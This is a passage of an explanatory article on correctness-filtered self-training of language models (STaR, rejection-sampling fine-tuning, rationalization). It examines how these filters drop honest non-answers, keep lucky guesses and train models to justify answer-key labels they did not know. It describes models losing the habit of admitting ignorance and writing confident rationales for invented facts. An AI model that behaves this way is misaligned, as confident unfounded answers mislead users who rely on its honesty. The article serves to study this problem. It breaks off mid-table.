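# Rejection-Sampling Self-Training and the Loss of Unanswerable Questions and Honest Non-Answers

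## What is correctness-filtered self-training, and what is an honest non-answer?

Self-training means training a model on outputs that it, or an earlier version of it, produced. For language models, this is usually a form of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples than the text the model first learned from. Self-training is attractive because it is cheaper than hiring people to write the examples. People who can write full solutions to mathematics problems are expensive, but there are many problems with known final answers, and the model can write out the working itself.

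Much of the working a model generates will be wrong, so many self-training methods apply a correctness filter before training on it. The filter keeps an output only if its final answer matches a reference answer or, for code, if it passes a test. The resulting collection of correct answers has no obvious place for questions the model cannot answer or for replies such as "I don't know".

### The STaR loop

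*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the procedure a simple form that later methods vary. It starts with a pretrained model, a few worked examples, and a large set of questions that come with answers but no worked solutions. The loop runs as follows.

1. Write a few-shot prompt, which is a handful of worked examples that the model reads before each new question. For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the prompt has ten. One asks where a shopper puts grapes just before checking out, reasons that the answer must be a place where groceries go before payment, and settles on "grocery cart".
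2. Have the model write a rationale, meaning the reasoning that precedes a final answer (also called a chain of thought), and then the answer. STaR takes the most probable token at each step, so each question gets one ordinary attempt per round.
3. Compare the answer with the reference answer. Nobody checks the rationale. The working assumption is that rationales which reach the correct answer are better than those which do not.
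4. If the answers match, keep the question, rationale and answer as a training example. If they differ, discard the output.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the kept examples. Going back to the original each time, instead of training one model further and further, is a guard against overfitting.
6. Sample again with the newly fine-tuned model, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

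Another branch, rationalization, gives the model the correct answer to each question it missed and has it write a rationale that reaches that answer. The model is then trained on this output with the answer removed from the prompt.

In mathematical terms the filter is a multiplication by one or zero. Zelikman and colleagues compare STaR to reinforcement learning, in which outputs earn rewards and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. For questions $x_i$ with reference answers $y_i$, sampled rationales $\hat r_i$ and sampled answers $\hat y_i$, the direction in which training moves the model $M$ is approximately

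$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p_M(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right].$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$ equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise, so an output whose answer doesn't match contributes nothing, even if the answer is close.

Zelikman and colleagues found that the loop made GPT-J, a public model with six billion parameters, more accurate than fine-tuning it to give answers directly, without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 68.8 percent with the loop and 72.5 percent with rationalization added, compared with 60.0 percent for direct answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy was low with both methods, at 10.1 percent for the loop without rationalization and 5.8 percent for direct answers. The examples for the 10.1 percent result came from only a quarter of the GSM8K training questions.

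### Before and after STaR

Researchers trained models to imitate improved versions of their own play before they applied the idea to language. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used it for the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. A tree search, the slow "expert", ran thousands of simulated games to choose each move in a sample of positions. The fast "apprentice" was a neural network that learned to imitate those moves and then guided the next search. The term now covers any repeated cycle in which a search or filter produces better outputs than the model usually gives and the model trains on them.

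Zelikman and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration, but they replaced Anthony and colleagues' search with an answer key. The Hex search produced a target move for every position in the sample, so no position fell out of the training data. An answer key on its own produces no rationale for a question that the model gets wrong, so that question can drop out of the data.

The next variant cut the loop to a single round and drew many more samples. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, named it rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT, an abbreviation others use for reinforcement finetuning). They drew up to 100 solutions per GSM8K question, discarded those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model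 rose from 35.9 to 41.7 percent. A 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing, which they attribute mainly to its correct solutions being too similar. Because they added the kept solutions to the human-written ones instead of replacing them, every question stayed in the training data, including those the model could not solve.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) appeared the same month and used a looser filter. It tested the method on machine translation, where a sentence has many acceptable translations. A learned reward model scored each sampled translation, and the translation model was then trained on those above a threshold, which rose from one training pass to the next. ReST belongs to the same family, but its filter is not strictly a correctness filter because the score is a matter of degree.

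ReST-EM returned to the right-or-wrong test. (EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps, here sampling and training.) In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) drew 32 solutions for each problem in MATH, a set of competition math problems, and 64 for each problem in the coding set APPS. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data, and left out human-written solutions. Like STaR, the method retrains the base model in every round. MATH accuracy rose by about six points for both a smaller and a larger version of Google's PaLM 2. On APPS most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered the score.

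By 2025 developers were using the filter as one stage of a longer pipeline. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. After a first phase of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. A separate process supplied about 200,000 more examples, including writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on the combined set and then ran a second phase of reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B were trained in much the same way.

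The step is still in regular use. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard method for training agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many actions. In software repair, the filter drops every run whose final patch fails the tests, and on hard tasks those runs are a large share of the total. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world tasks, places the step between two phases of reinforcement learning, with four attempts per query and about a million examples kept. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) also classifies the questions as easy if every sampled response is correct, uncertain if only some are, and hard if none are. Its fine-tuning set includes the uncertain questions and a controlled proportion of the easy ones. It deliberately leaves out the hard ones, on the grounds that they are too far beyond the model's current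 ability and would introduce erroneous reasoning.

### Unsolved questions, unanswerable questions and honest non-answers

A "hard" question in that scheme is an unsolved question, meaning that it has a correct answer but the current model does not reach it in the samples drawn. For example, with worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J got fewer than one in a hundred two-digit sums such as 47 + 38 right, so nearly all of them were unsolved when Zelikman and colleagues began. After one round of STaR with rationalization, it got 32 percent right. Whether a question is unsolved therefore depends on the model and the number of attempts, and can change from one round to the next. Many questions can remain unsolved even when the training works well. Singh and colleagues had at least one correct model-written solution for about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems in MATH.

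An unanswerable question is one that nobody could answer as posed. For example, "Maria buys three packs of pencils. How many pencils does she have?" omits the number of pencils in a pack. Other unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, such as one asking for the date of an event that never happened. More samples, more rounds or a larger model will not make these questions answerable.

Some answer keys mark one option as correct even when the question is ambiguous. Zelikman and colleagues note that CommonsenseQA contains fundamentally ambiguous questions, and give the example of a man who buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. The options include both an airport and a train station, and the key gives the train station. A careful reader might well reply that the question doesn't give enough information to choose. A correctness filter would discard that reply, but would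 keep a lucky guess of the train station and add its rationale to the training data.

That careful reply is an honest non-answer, also called an abstention. An honest non-answer declines to give a definite answer because the model does not know it or because the question does not determine one, as in "I can't tell, since the question doesn't say how many pencils are in a pack." The term describes a reply, whereas "unsolved" and "unanswerable" describe questions. An honest non-answer can be an appropriate reply to an unsolved question too. "I don't know" would have been an honest response to 47 + 38 from GPT-J at the start of training, but it would be untrue from a model that gets such sums right nearly every time. A refusal on safety grounds is different because the model may well have the answer and withhold it.

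The filter removes honest non-answers along with wrong answers. The reference answer to 47 + 38 is 85. Neither "I don't know" nor "75" matches it, so the indicator in the formula above is zero for both, and both replies are dropped from the training set. The difference between them matters to a user, because "75" is misleading and "I don't know" is a reason to look elsewhere, but the comparison has only two outcomes. Replacing exact matching with a model as judge may not add a third outcome. The example judging prompt in *DeepSeek-R1* supplies a reference answer and allows two verdicts, correct and incorrect. A coding agent that accurately reports that it could not find the fault, and submits no working patch, would be removed along with the agents that submitted bad patches.

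The correctness filter discards both wrong answers and abstentions. A guess has some chance of being right and passing the filter, about one in five on a five-option question, but a plain "I don't know" has none.

The filter rejects non-answers because of what the reference answers contain, even if its builder has nothing against abstention. If the reference answer to the pencil question were "cannot be determined", a non-answer would pass and a confident number would fail. The mathematics and coding sets described above pair each question with a definite answer or a set of tests, so a non-answer to a question the model has not solved has nothing to match. A model may also train on data that does not go through this filter. DeepSeek's separate 200,000 examples included factual questions, and honest non-answers could in principle be included there.

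### Calibration is a different property from abstention

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The model may state its confidence, as in "I am 70 percent sure", or researchers may measure it, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its answer or from the share of repeated samples that agree. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses this kind of agreement in its filter, as a sign that the reasoning is reliable and not a lucky guess. If a model gives 100 answers at 70 percent confidence and about 70 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident.

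The usual summary figure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90 percent confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 60 percent, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05. Zero is perfect, though a model can score zero in an unhelpful way, by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer and so never separating what it knows from what it does not.

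Abstention concerns what the model writes, so a well-calibrated model may still never abstain. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10 percent to its best answer on each of 100 difficult questions, and ten of those answers are right. Its calibration on these questions is perfect, but if it always prints its best answer without a hedge, the user receives 90 wrong answers and no "I don't know". To abstain, the model must also acquire a rule for when to decline, such as whenever its confidence is below one half. A model can also abstain often and be poorly calibrated. It might decline half of all questions, claim 95 percent confidence on the rest and get 60 percent of those right. Tracking ECE over several rounds of self-training would therefore not show whether a model had stopped abstaining.

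## What does the filter do with a question the model cannot answer?

If no reply to a question matches the reference answer, the correctness filter removes every reply, and the question drops out of the training set. The questions lost this way are the hardest for the model, so they are also the ones where "I don't know" would most often have been an honest reply.

### The chance that a question survives

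Whether a question stays in the data depends on its pass rate, which is the probability that one sampled output is correct, and on the number of samples. Call the pass rate $p$ and the number of samples $k$. If the samples are independent, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The question survives if at least one passes, which has probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A question that the model gets right once in fifty attempts has a pass rate of 0.02. With four samples, the filter keeps it with probability $1-0.98^4$, or about 8 percent, and with 100 samples this rises to about 87 percent.

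| Pass rate | 4 samples | 32 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 34% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 8% | 48% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A question needs only one correct reply to stay in the training set, but its weight there depends on the number of correct replies, which averages $kp$ for $k$ samples and a pass rate of $p$. With 32 samples, a question with a pass rate of 90 percent supplies about 29 training examples on average, while one with a pass rate of 2 percent supplies 0.64. Each appears once in the original list of questions, but the easier one has 45 times as much weight in the training set.

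### Two worked questions

Suppose a model's replies to one question are 30 percent correct, 50 percent wrong and 20 percent honest non-answers. Its replies to a harder question are never correct, with 60 percent wrong and 40 percent honest non-answers. If we sample 100 replies to each question, the filter keeps, on average, 30 replies to the easier question and none to the harder one. It discards every non-answer, about 60 in total, along with about 110 wrong answers.

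The effect on the model follows from the formula for STaR's training direction, in which only outputs with correct answers count. To see what this does to non-answers, treat the three kinds of reply as three outcomes with probabilities $\pi_c$ (correct), $\pi_w$ (wrong) and $\pi_n$ (non-answer). The model computes these from three internal scores, and raising one score raises that outcome's probability and lowers the other two. (This is the softmax function, which language models use to choose each word.) Making a correct reply more likely changes the three scores in the proportions $1-\pi_c$, $-\pi_w$ and $-\pi_n$. Since the indicator equals one only for correct replies, which occur with probability $\pi_c$, the average change for the easier question is

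$$\pi_c\,(1-\pi_c,\,-\pi_w,\,-\pi_n) = 0.3 \times (0.7,\,-0.5,\,-0.2) = (0.21,\,-0.15,\,-0.06).$$

The last entry is negative even though the model never trained on a non-answer. The three probabilities must add up to one, so correct replies can only become more common if the others become rarer. One step of size 1 would move the shares from 30, 50 and 20 percent to about 37, 44 and 19 percent. Wrong answers fall faster at first because there are more of them, but enough training pushes both wrong answers and non-answers towards zero. This may do no harm on this question, because a non-answer is unnecessary once the model can answer reliably.

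For the harder question, $\pi_c$ is zero, so every entry is zero. The filter neither penalizes the 60 wrong answers nor rewards the 40 honest non-answers. Zelikman and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their loop, which gets no direct training signal from problems the model fails to solve and stops improving once the model stops solving new problems.

The model's behaviour on the harder question can still change, but only by generalization from other questions. The same network replies to both questions, and training on the easier one alters it. Since every training example gives a definite answer, the model may start giving more definite answers everywhere. It may also learn a method that solves the harder question. We can't tell from the formula which of these will happen, because the harder question has no term in it.

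Reinforcement learning can leave the same gap. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforce-Ada*, the trainer samples a group of replies to each question and scores each reply by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the spread of the rewards. On the easier question, a correct reply would score about +1.5 and a wrong answer or a non-answer about −0.65, so GRPO directly penalizes non-answers as much as wrong answers. On the harder question, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

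### Lucky guesses

A model's pass rate can be above zero even when it is only guessing. Random guessing on a five-option question gives a pass rate of 0.2. In ten samples, the chance of at least one correct guess is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent, and on average two guesses pass the filter.

This changes the second worked example. Suppose the harder question has five options and the 60 replies previously counted as wrong are instead blind guesses, so about 12 of them match the reference answer. The filter now keeps those 12 guesses and discards all 40 non-answers. The question therefore enters the training data and, like the easier one, pushes non-answers towards zero, although the model still doesn't know the answer.

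STaR makes a single attempt at each question per round, which limits how many guesses pass the filter. But Zelikman and colleagues note that simple rules, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, raise the success rate on CommonsenseQA from 20 to about 30 percent without any reasoning. They also print examples of correct answers with poor rationales. In one, a squirrel has run up to its home and the question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model's rationale is that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is "tree". This rationale would pass the filter because the answer matches the key.

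The STaR paper reports that the model must start out better than chance for the first round to work. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on arithmetic. The paper also reports that tasks whose answers are easy to guess, such as yes-or-no questions, yield many poor rationales. Ten blind guesses at a yes-or-no question include at least one correct answer 99.9 percent of the time. The paper leaves open how to filter out these poor rationales.

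Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable words more likely to appear, can produce more correct answers, but some will be correct by accident. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 instead of showing the model the answer, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with the basic loop. The researchers attribute this to correct answers that followed incorrect reasoning. In the arithmetic task, the written working eventually became meaningless.

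Later work has had better results with high temperatures. Singh and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and still improved accuracy on competition mathematics. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) found that a temperature of 1.5 consistently increased the number of problems solved at least once, without a severe loss of quality. Their test included programming, which may be part of the reason, since a program that must pass hidden tests is hard to get right by luck. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sum of two long numbers is also hard to guess, and Zelikman and colleagues saw the clearest damage in arithmetic. The later models were also much stronger than GPT-J, which probably matters too.

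*K-STaR* (Li and Zhang, 2026) compared several self-training methods on two models of seven and eight billion parameters. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning scored 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than STaR on two sets of problems with numerical answers, but 1.5 to 3.2 points lower on multiple-choice CommonsenseQA and yes-or-no StrategyQA. On StrategyQA, both methods did worse than fine-tuning the model on the reference answers. This pattern is consistent with extra samples letting in more lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

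Li and Zhang also added a second model that scores each step of a rationale, which raised the average accuracy of rejection-sampling fine-tuning by about 3.5 points. The gain was about six points on GSM8K but only one to two points on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no sets. Correct answers with faulty working are evidently a problem in mathematics too, where blind guessing rarely succeeds.

### The skew towards easy questions

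Zelikman and colleagues report that, without rationalization, STaR's training set covered 69.7 percent of the CommonsenseQA training questions and 25.0 percent of those in GSM8K. It left out roughly 2,950 of 9,741 questions in CommonsenseQA and 5,600 of 7,473 in GSM8K. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because STaR used GPT-J, a weak model by present standards. The CommonsenseQA figure also includes lucky guesses, so the model probably produced sound rationales for fewer than 69.7 percent of the questions.

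Stronger models and more samples reduce the number of missing questions, but the remaining data still favours easy ones. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a widely used set of mathematics solutions. Its makers sampled solutions from GPT-3.5 and kept those with correct answers. Developers used the set to train other models, so this is not self-training, but the filter is the same. The MATH problems in the set are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and level 5 is the largest group in MATH. The sampling produced no correct solution for 51.1 percent of the level 5 problems, and solutions to the rest made up only 10.5 percent of the final set. Tong and colleagues attribute the skew mainly to drawing the same number of samples for every question. They note that it is milder on GSM8K, where most questions are easy enough for a few samples to include a correct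 answer.

The same skew appears when a model trains on its own outputs. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, ran a self-training loop on four models of seven or eight billion parameters. The self-generated solutions contained a smaller share of hard problems than the original data, and they were shorter and more predictably worded. Ding and colleagues call this tail narrowing and found that it worsened over successive rounds.

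One experiment tested whether the missing questions held the models back by inserting the reference solution from the original dataset whenever a question had no correct reply. Models trained this way did better than models trained with the ordinary loop across the settings tested, and the gap was large when the loop drew only one or two samples per question. This is fairly good evidence that the lost questions matter, but it isn't conclusive. The inserted solutions also gave the models reasoning they hadn't produced themselves, which may explain some of the gain.

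Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem, which corrects part of the skew. In the earlier example with 32 samples, this limit cuts the easy question's contribution from 29 examples to ten and leaves the hard one's average at 0.64, so the ratio falls from 45 to about 16. The limit can't help a question for which the model produced no correct solution. On MATH, Singh and colleagues found the largest gains on questions that the base model had answered correctly between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and smaller gains on questions below 25 percent. This roughly fits the survival formula, since questions in the middle range almost always get at least one correct solution in 32 samples and still have room to improve.

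### Whether more sampling solves the problem

Xiong and colleagues argue that the training signal is lost because the developer has drawn too few samples. They call the loss a "statistical artifact" of undersampling rather than a limit of the model. They tested a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on part of a public problem set. Its accuracy was 26.5 percent with a single sample, but with 256 samples per problem it solved 81.3 percent of the problems at least once. Tong and colleagues report a similar result for a stronger model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL. It solved 90 percent of a 500-problem test set at least once with more than 100 samples, and over 99 percent with enough samples.

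Most questions need far fewer than 256 samples, so several methods draw more samples only for the difficult ones. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple version that draws two samples for every question, ten more for those with no correct reply, and 100 more for those that still have none. A question with a pass rate of 2 percent has about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one correct reply by the end of the third stage, while an easy question usually needs only the first two samples. Xiong and colleagues apply the same principle to reinforcement learning. One version of their method keeps sampling until it has a set number of correct replies, and another estimates each question's pass rate and draws more samples for questions where it is low.

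Tong and colleagues set a target number of correct solutions for each question. Their "Uniform" method sampled until every question had 40. "Prop2Diff" made the target proportional to difficulty, with up to 192 for the hardest questions. They compared both with ordinary rejection sampling, using about 590,000 examples in each case. For Llama3-8B, accuracy on MATH rose from 39.7 percent with ordinary sampling to 45.3 with Uniform and 46.6 with Prop2Diff. On GSM8K, where the original skew toward easy questions was mild, there was little difference. Two models that were already stronger at mathematics gained only about one point on average across six tests.

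One side experiment relevant to the survival formula used the ordinary dataset but made sure that every difficult question had at least one correct solution. This did little to improve accuracy on MATH. Apparently, keeping a hard question in the data with only one example is not enough.

The computing required rises quickly. To build the final datasets, Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples, which took about 160 days on a single A100 graphics processor, and more than 95 percent of the questions reached their targets. They point out that this sampling needs to be done only once, because many developers can reuse the data. Reuse helps less in self-training, where each round needs new samples from the latest model.

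Further sampling also brings diminishing returns. Ding and colleagues first sampled eight solutions per question, then gave the model up to 64 or up to 128 further attempts at the questions it got right less than half the time. The table shows the share of training questions with at least one correct solution.

| Model | 8 samples | Resampling up to 64 | Resampling up to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.6% | 77.1% | 80.7% |
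| Mistral-7B | 61.9% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.6% | 86.4% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 79.8% | 91.5% | 92.2% |

Doubling the limit from 64 to 128 added less than four points for every model. Average accuracy on the three training datasets barely changed for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B and fell slightly for the other two models. By then, most of the recoverable questions were already in the data.

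Gurung and colleagues ran a harder test, using only problems near the limit of a model's ability. They selected programming problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most twice in 64 attempts and trained the model on its own correct solutions to them. They then tested it on similarly difficult problems from two other test sets, with eight attempts at each. The untrained model solved 0.9 percent. Training on four samples per problem raised this to 1.1 percent, and training on 64 raised it to 1.8 percent.

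Gurung and colleagues think this happens because separate samples from the same model tend to repeat one approach. In one of their alternatives, the model first lists several different approaches to a problem and then writes a solution using each. This raised the success rate to 7.6 percent with only four solutions per problem. In the survival formula, asking for different approaches can raise $p$, while ordinary resampling raises $k$.

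They also trained a model only on the failed solutions from this more varied set. It reached 5.4 percent, three times the result from training on only the correct solutions among 64 ordinary samples. The filter can therefore discard useful training material. Here, though, that material was failed attempts at a solution, so the experiment does not measure the value of honest non-answers.

It is also unclear how far to favour hard questions. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning in general and not self-training, found that choosing examples at random worked as well as or better than choosing them by difficulty. It suggests this is because difficulty-based methods pick from a narrower part of the data, and random selection did match the full dataset most closely in every comparison. This is a reason for caution about methods like Prop2Diff, although Tong and colleagues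 got good results with it. The same concern applies to the ordinary filter, which also selects by difficulty but favours easy questions.

### What more sampling cannot do

More sampling helps with an unsolved question only if the model sometimes reaches the correct answer. Theoretical guarantees for rejection sampling depend on this condition. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) proves that a model will very probably produce at least one correct solution per question after a certain number of samples, if it already gives correct solutions enough probability. A more general version allows this assumption to fail on a small fraction of questions, but the guarantee doesn't cover those questions.

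Rescuing an unsolved question by sampling more can also train the model to stop giving honest non-answers to it. Suppose the harder question from the worked example instead gets 2 percent correct replies, 58 percent wrong replies and 40 percent honest non-answers. With four samples, the question will probably drop out of the data, and training will have no direct effect on the non-answers. If the developer keeps sampling until there are 40 correct solutions, which takes about 2,000 attempts, the question enters the training set with 40 definite answers and no non-answers. Training then pushes the rate of non-answers towards zero. This is worthwhile if the model learns to solve the question, but otherwise the model stops admitting ignorance on a question it usually gets wrong.

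More sampling cannot keep an unanswerable question in the training set if its pass rate is zero, because the survival formula then gives zero for any number of samples. Giving the question more weight doesn't help either, since there is no correct reply to weight. Methods that direct more samples to difficult questions may still draw many samples for it. One version of the method that Xiong and colleagues propose keeps the estimated pass rate above zero so that it never permanently stops sampling a difficult question. An unanswerable question in the same dataset would also keep receiving a large share of the samples, up to any limit the developer had set. Tong and colleagues limit the number of attempts because sampling could otherwise continue indefinitely on very difficult or faulty questions.

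A developer can't distinguish a very difficult question from a faulty one by counting failures. A model that answers a question correctly 1 percent of the time still has about an 8 percent chance of failing it 256 times in a row. In the test by Xiong and colleagues, 256 samples produced no correct answer for 18.7 percent of the problems. Some of these problems may have been very difficult, and others may have had an error in the question or the answer key.

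An unanswerable question may also have a pass rate above zero if the answer key gives it a definite answer. Suppose whoever wrote the key to the question about Maria's three packs of pencils assumed ten in each pack and entered 30. A reply that points out the missing number will fail, while one that assumes ten pencils per pack will pass. If 2 percent of replies make that assumption, the chance that at least one enters the training data is 8 percent with four samples and 87 percent with 100. Extra sampling therefore makes the model much more likely to train on a rationale that invents the missing fact.

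## What happens when the model is shown the answer and asked to explain it?

Rationalization can often recover a question that the model never gets right, no matter how many samples are drawn, because the prompt includes the reference answer and the model only has to write the reasoning. The question then enters the training set with a full rationale and a correct answer, although the model had just failed to answer it.

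### How rationalization works

In STaR, rationalization follows the ordinary attempts of each round. Zelikman and colleagues do it as follows.

1. Collect the questions that the model got wrong.
2. Add the reference answer to each prompt as a hint. In CommonsenseQA the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option, and the worked examples in the prompt carry the same mark. In the addition task, the prompt gives the sum before the model writes its working.
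3. Have the model write a rationale in the usual style, followed by an answer.
4. Apply the correctness filter again. The hint makes a match more likely but does not guarantee one.
5. Delete the hint from the prompt, and store the question, rationale and answer with the ordinary training examples.
6. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the combined set.

After step 5, nothing in the training data distinguishes a hinted example from an unhinted one. Users will not supply an answer key, so the model has to learn to get to the answer from the question alone. It is therefore trained on each hinted rationale as if it had produced that rationale without the hint.

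The main argument for rationalization is that failed questions otherwise give no training signal. Hints add difficult questions to the training set, which also makes it larger. An ordinary attempt draws a rationale $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question, and a hinted attempt draws it from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where $y$ is the answer. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the second distribution may be a better place to search for rationales, since a model that has the answer can work backwards from it. Rationalization also takes much less compute than drawing many samples per question.

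The addition task suits this method well. Without hints, GPT-J generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it could do sums one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once. A mistake in the working usually led to a wrong total, so the filter removed most faulty rationales. It was less reliable when the model had seen the total in advance.

### How much the hints added

The gains outside arithmetic were smaller. The table compares STaR with and without rationalization and shows where the training examples for the hinted run came from.

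| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| Accuracy with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Training questions solved unaided | 78.2% | 28.2% |
| Training questions added through hints | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Training questions still left out | 13.3% | 71.3% |

In CommonsenseQA, the model used hints to produce rationales for about 830 questions, but about 1,300 still had none. It also solved 78.2 percent of the training questions unaided, compared with 69.7 percent in the run without hints. Training on hinted rationales seems to have helped with other questions too, although some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses.

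The GSM8K result is much weaker. The gain of 0.6 points amounts to about eight of the 1,319 test questions, and the hinted run also had ten more rounds of training. Zelikman and colleagues say that rationalization did not substantially improve performance there. Of the questions GPT-J could not solve unaided, hints added only about 37 to the final training set, fewer than one in a hundred, and left out some 5,300. It seems GPT-J could rarely write working that ended in the right number, even with that number in the prompt.

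### Training on answers the model did not know

Consider again the harder question from the earlier worked example, with 60 percent wrong answers and 40 percent honest non-answers. Under the correctness filter alone, it had no direct effect on training. With rationalization, the scores for correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers change in the proportions

$$(1-\pi_c,\,-\pi_w,\,-\pi_n) \approx (1,\,-0.6,\,-0.4).$$

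With enough training on this example, wrong answers and non-answers both fall towards zero. "I don't know" was an accurate reply to this question, but the training data now shows the model working out the answer.

A hinted example can also influence training more than an unhinted one. Zelikman and colleagues note that unhinted examples come from questions on which the model is already most confident, so they give a weaker training signal, at least in the first round. This matches the formula, whose first entry is about 1 for a question the model almost never gets right but only 0.1 for one it gets right 90 percent of the time. Training therefore pushes the model hardest towards a definite answer on the questions it knew least about.

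The effect on honesty depends on what the model learns from these examples. If it learns a method that solves the question, it no longer needs to give a non-answer. If it only memorizes the answer, its behavior on other questions may not change. It could also learn a habit of arguing fluently to a conclusion on any question it can't solve. Hinted rationales could encourage this habit, since a rationale written with the answer in view is likely to express little doubt.

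The STaR experiments did not measure abstention, so we cannot tell from them which of these happened. Later work hints at a problem. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR with rationalization as a baseline and says this kind of training often makes calibration much worse. *See, Think, Learn* (2025), which trains models on questions about images, says STaR with rationalization encourages incorrect reasoning, but bases this on a single example.

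### Labels on unanswerable and ambiguous questions

An unanswerable question has no true answer to use as a hint. If the answer key still lists a definite answer, rationalization trains the model to justify it like any other.

For example, in the ambiguous CommonsenseQA question, a man is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. If the model chooses the airport or declines to choose, the rationalization prompt marks "train station" as correct, and the model is asked to argue for it.

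Zelikman and colleagues print one such output, in which the rationale "the airport is a place where people can wait for flights" is followed by the conclusion that the answer is the train station. The output still passes the correctness filter. It comes from a variant that left some hints in the training prompts to keep the model able to use them. The model had apparently learned that the marked option was always the final answer, regardless of the reasoning.

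A stronger model would probably write a better defence. It might suppose, for example, that the man lives in London, where trains from France arrive. The rationale would then be coherent but rest on a detail that isn't in the question. Human reviewers may not catch this. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated wrong options in commonsense multiple-choice questions as more plausible, on average, after reading a language model's argument for them.

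Hints also make a bad label more likely to enter the training data. In the earlier example, where the key gives 30 for the question about Maria's pencils, four unhinted samples had only an 8 percent chance of putting that answer into the training set. With a hint, the question enters the data whenever the model writes a solution that ends in 30, which a capable model can easily do.

Bad labels will also be more common among the hinted examples than in the original dataset, because rationalization applies only to questions where the model's answer differed from the key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have arbitrary labels, and the model matches the key on 20 percent of those and 80 percent of the rest. It then receives hints on 40 questions with arbitrary labels and 190 others, so arbitrary labels make up 17 percent of the hinted questions, compared with 5 percent of the original dataset.

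The share of hinted questions with arbitrary labels grows as the model improves. If the model matches the key on 98 percent of the sound questions, it misses only 19 of them, and that share reaches 68 percent. These numbers are invented, but arbitrary labels will be overrepresented among the hinted questions whenever a model agrees with sound labels more often than with arbitrary ones.

If the answer key instead gave "cannot be determined" for the pencil question, the model would have to explain which fact is missing, and rationalization would add an honest non-answer to the training set.

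### A controlled experiment with a stronger model

STaR's results do not isolate the effect of the hint, because the hinted run also trained on more questions. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference. It used Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, to write two sets of rationales. The prompt for one set contained only the problem, while the prompt for the other also included the reference answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it.

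Lee and colleagues applied the same correctness filter to both sets, then kept only the 935 mathematics problems that the model had solved under both prompts, with one rationale per problem in each set. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set in the same way, and repeated the training three times. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test | Trained without hints | Trained with hints | Loss in points |
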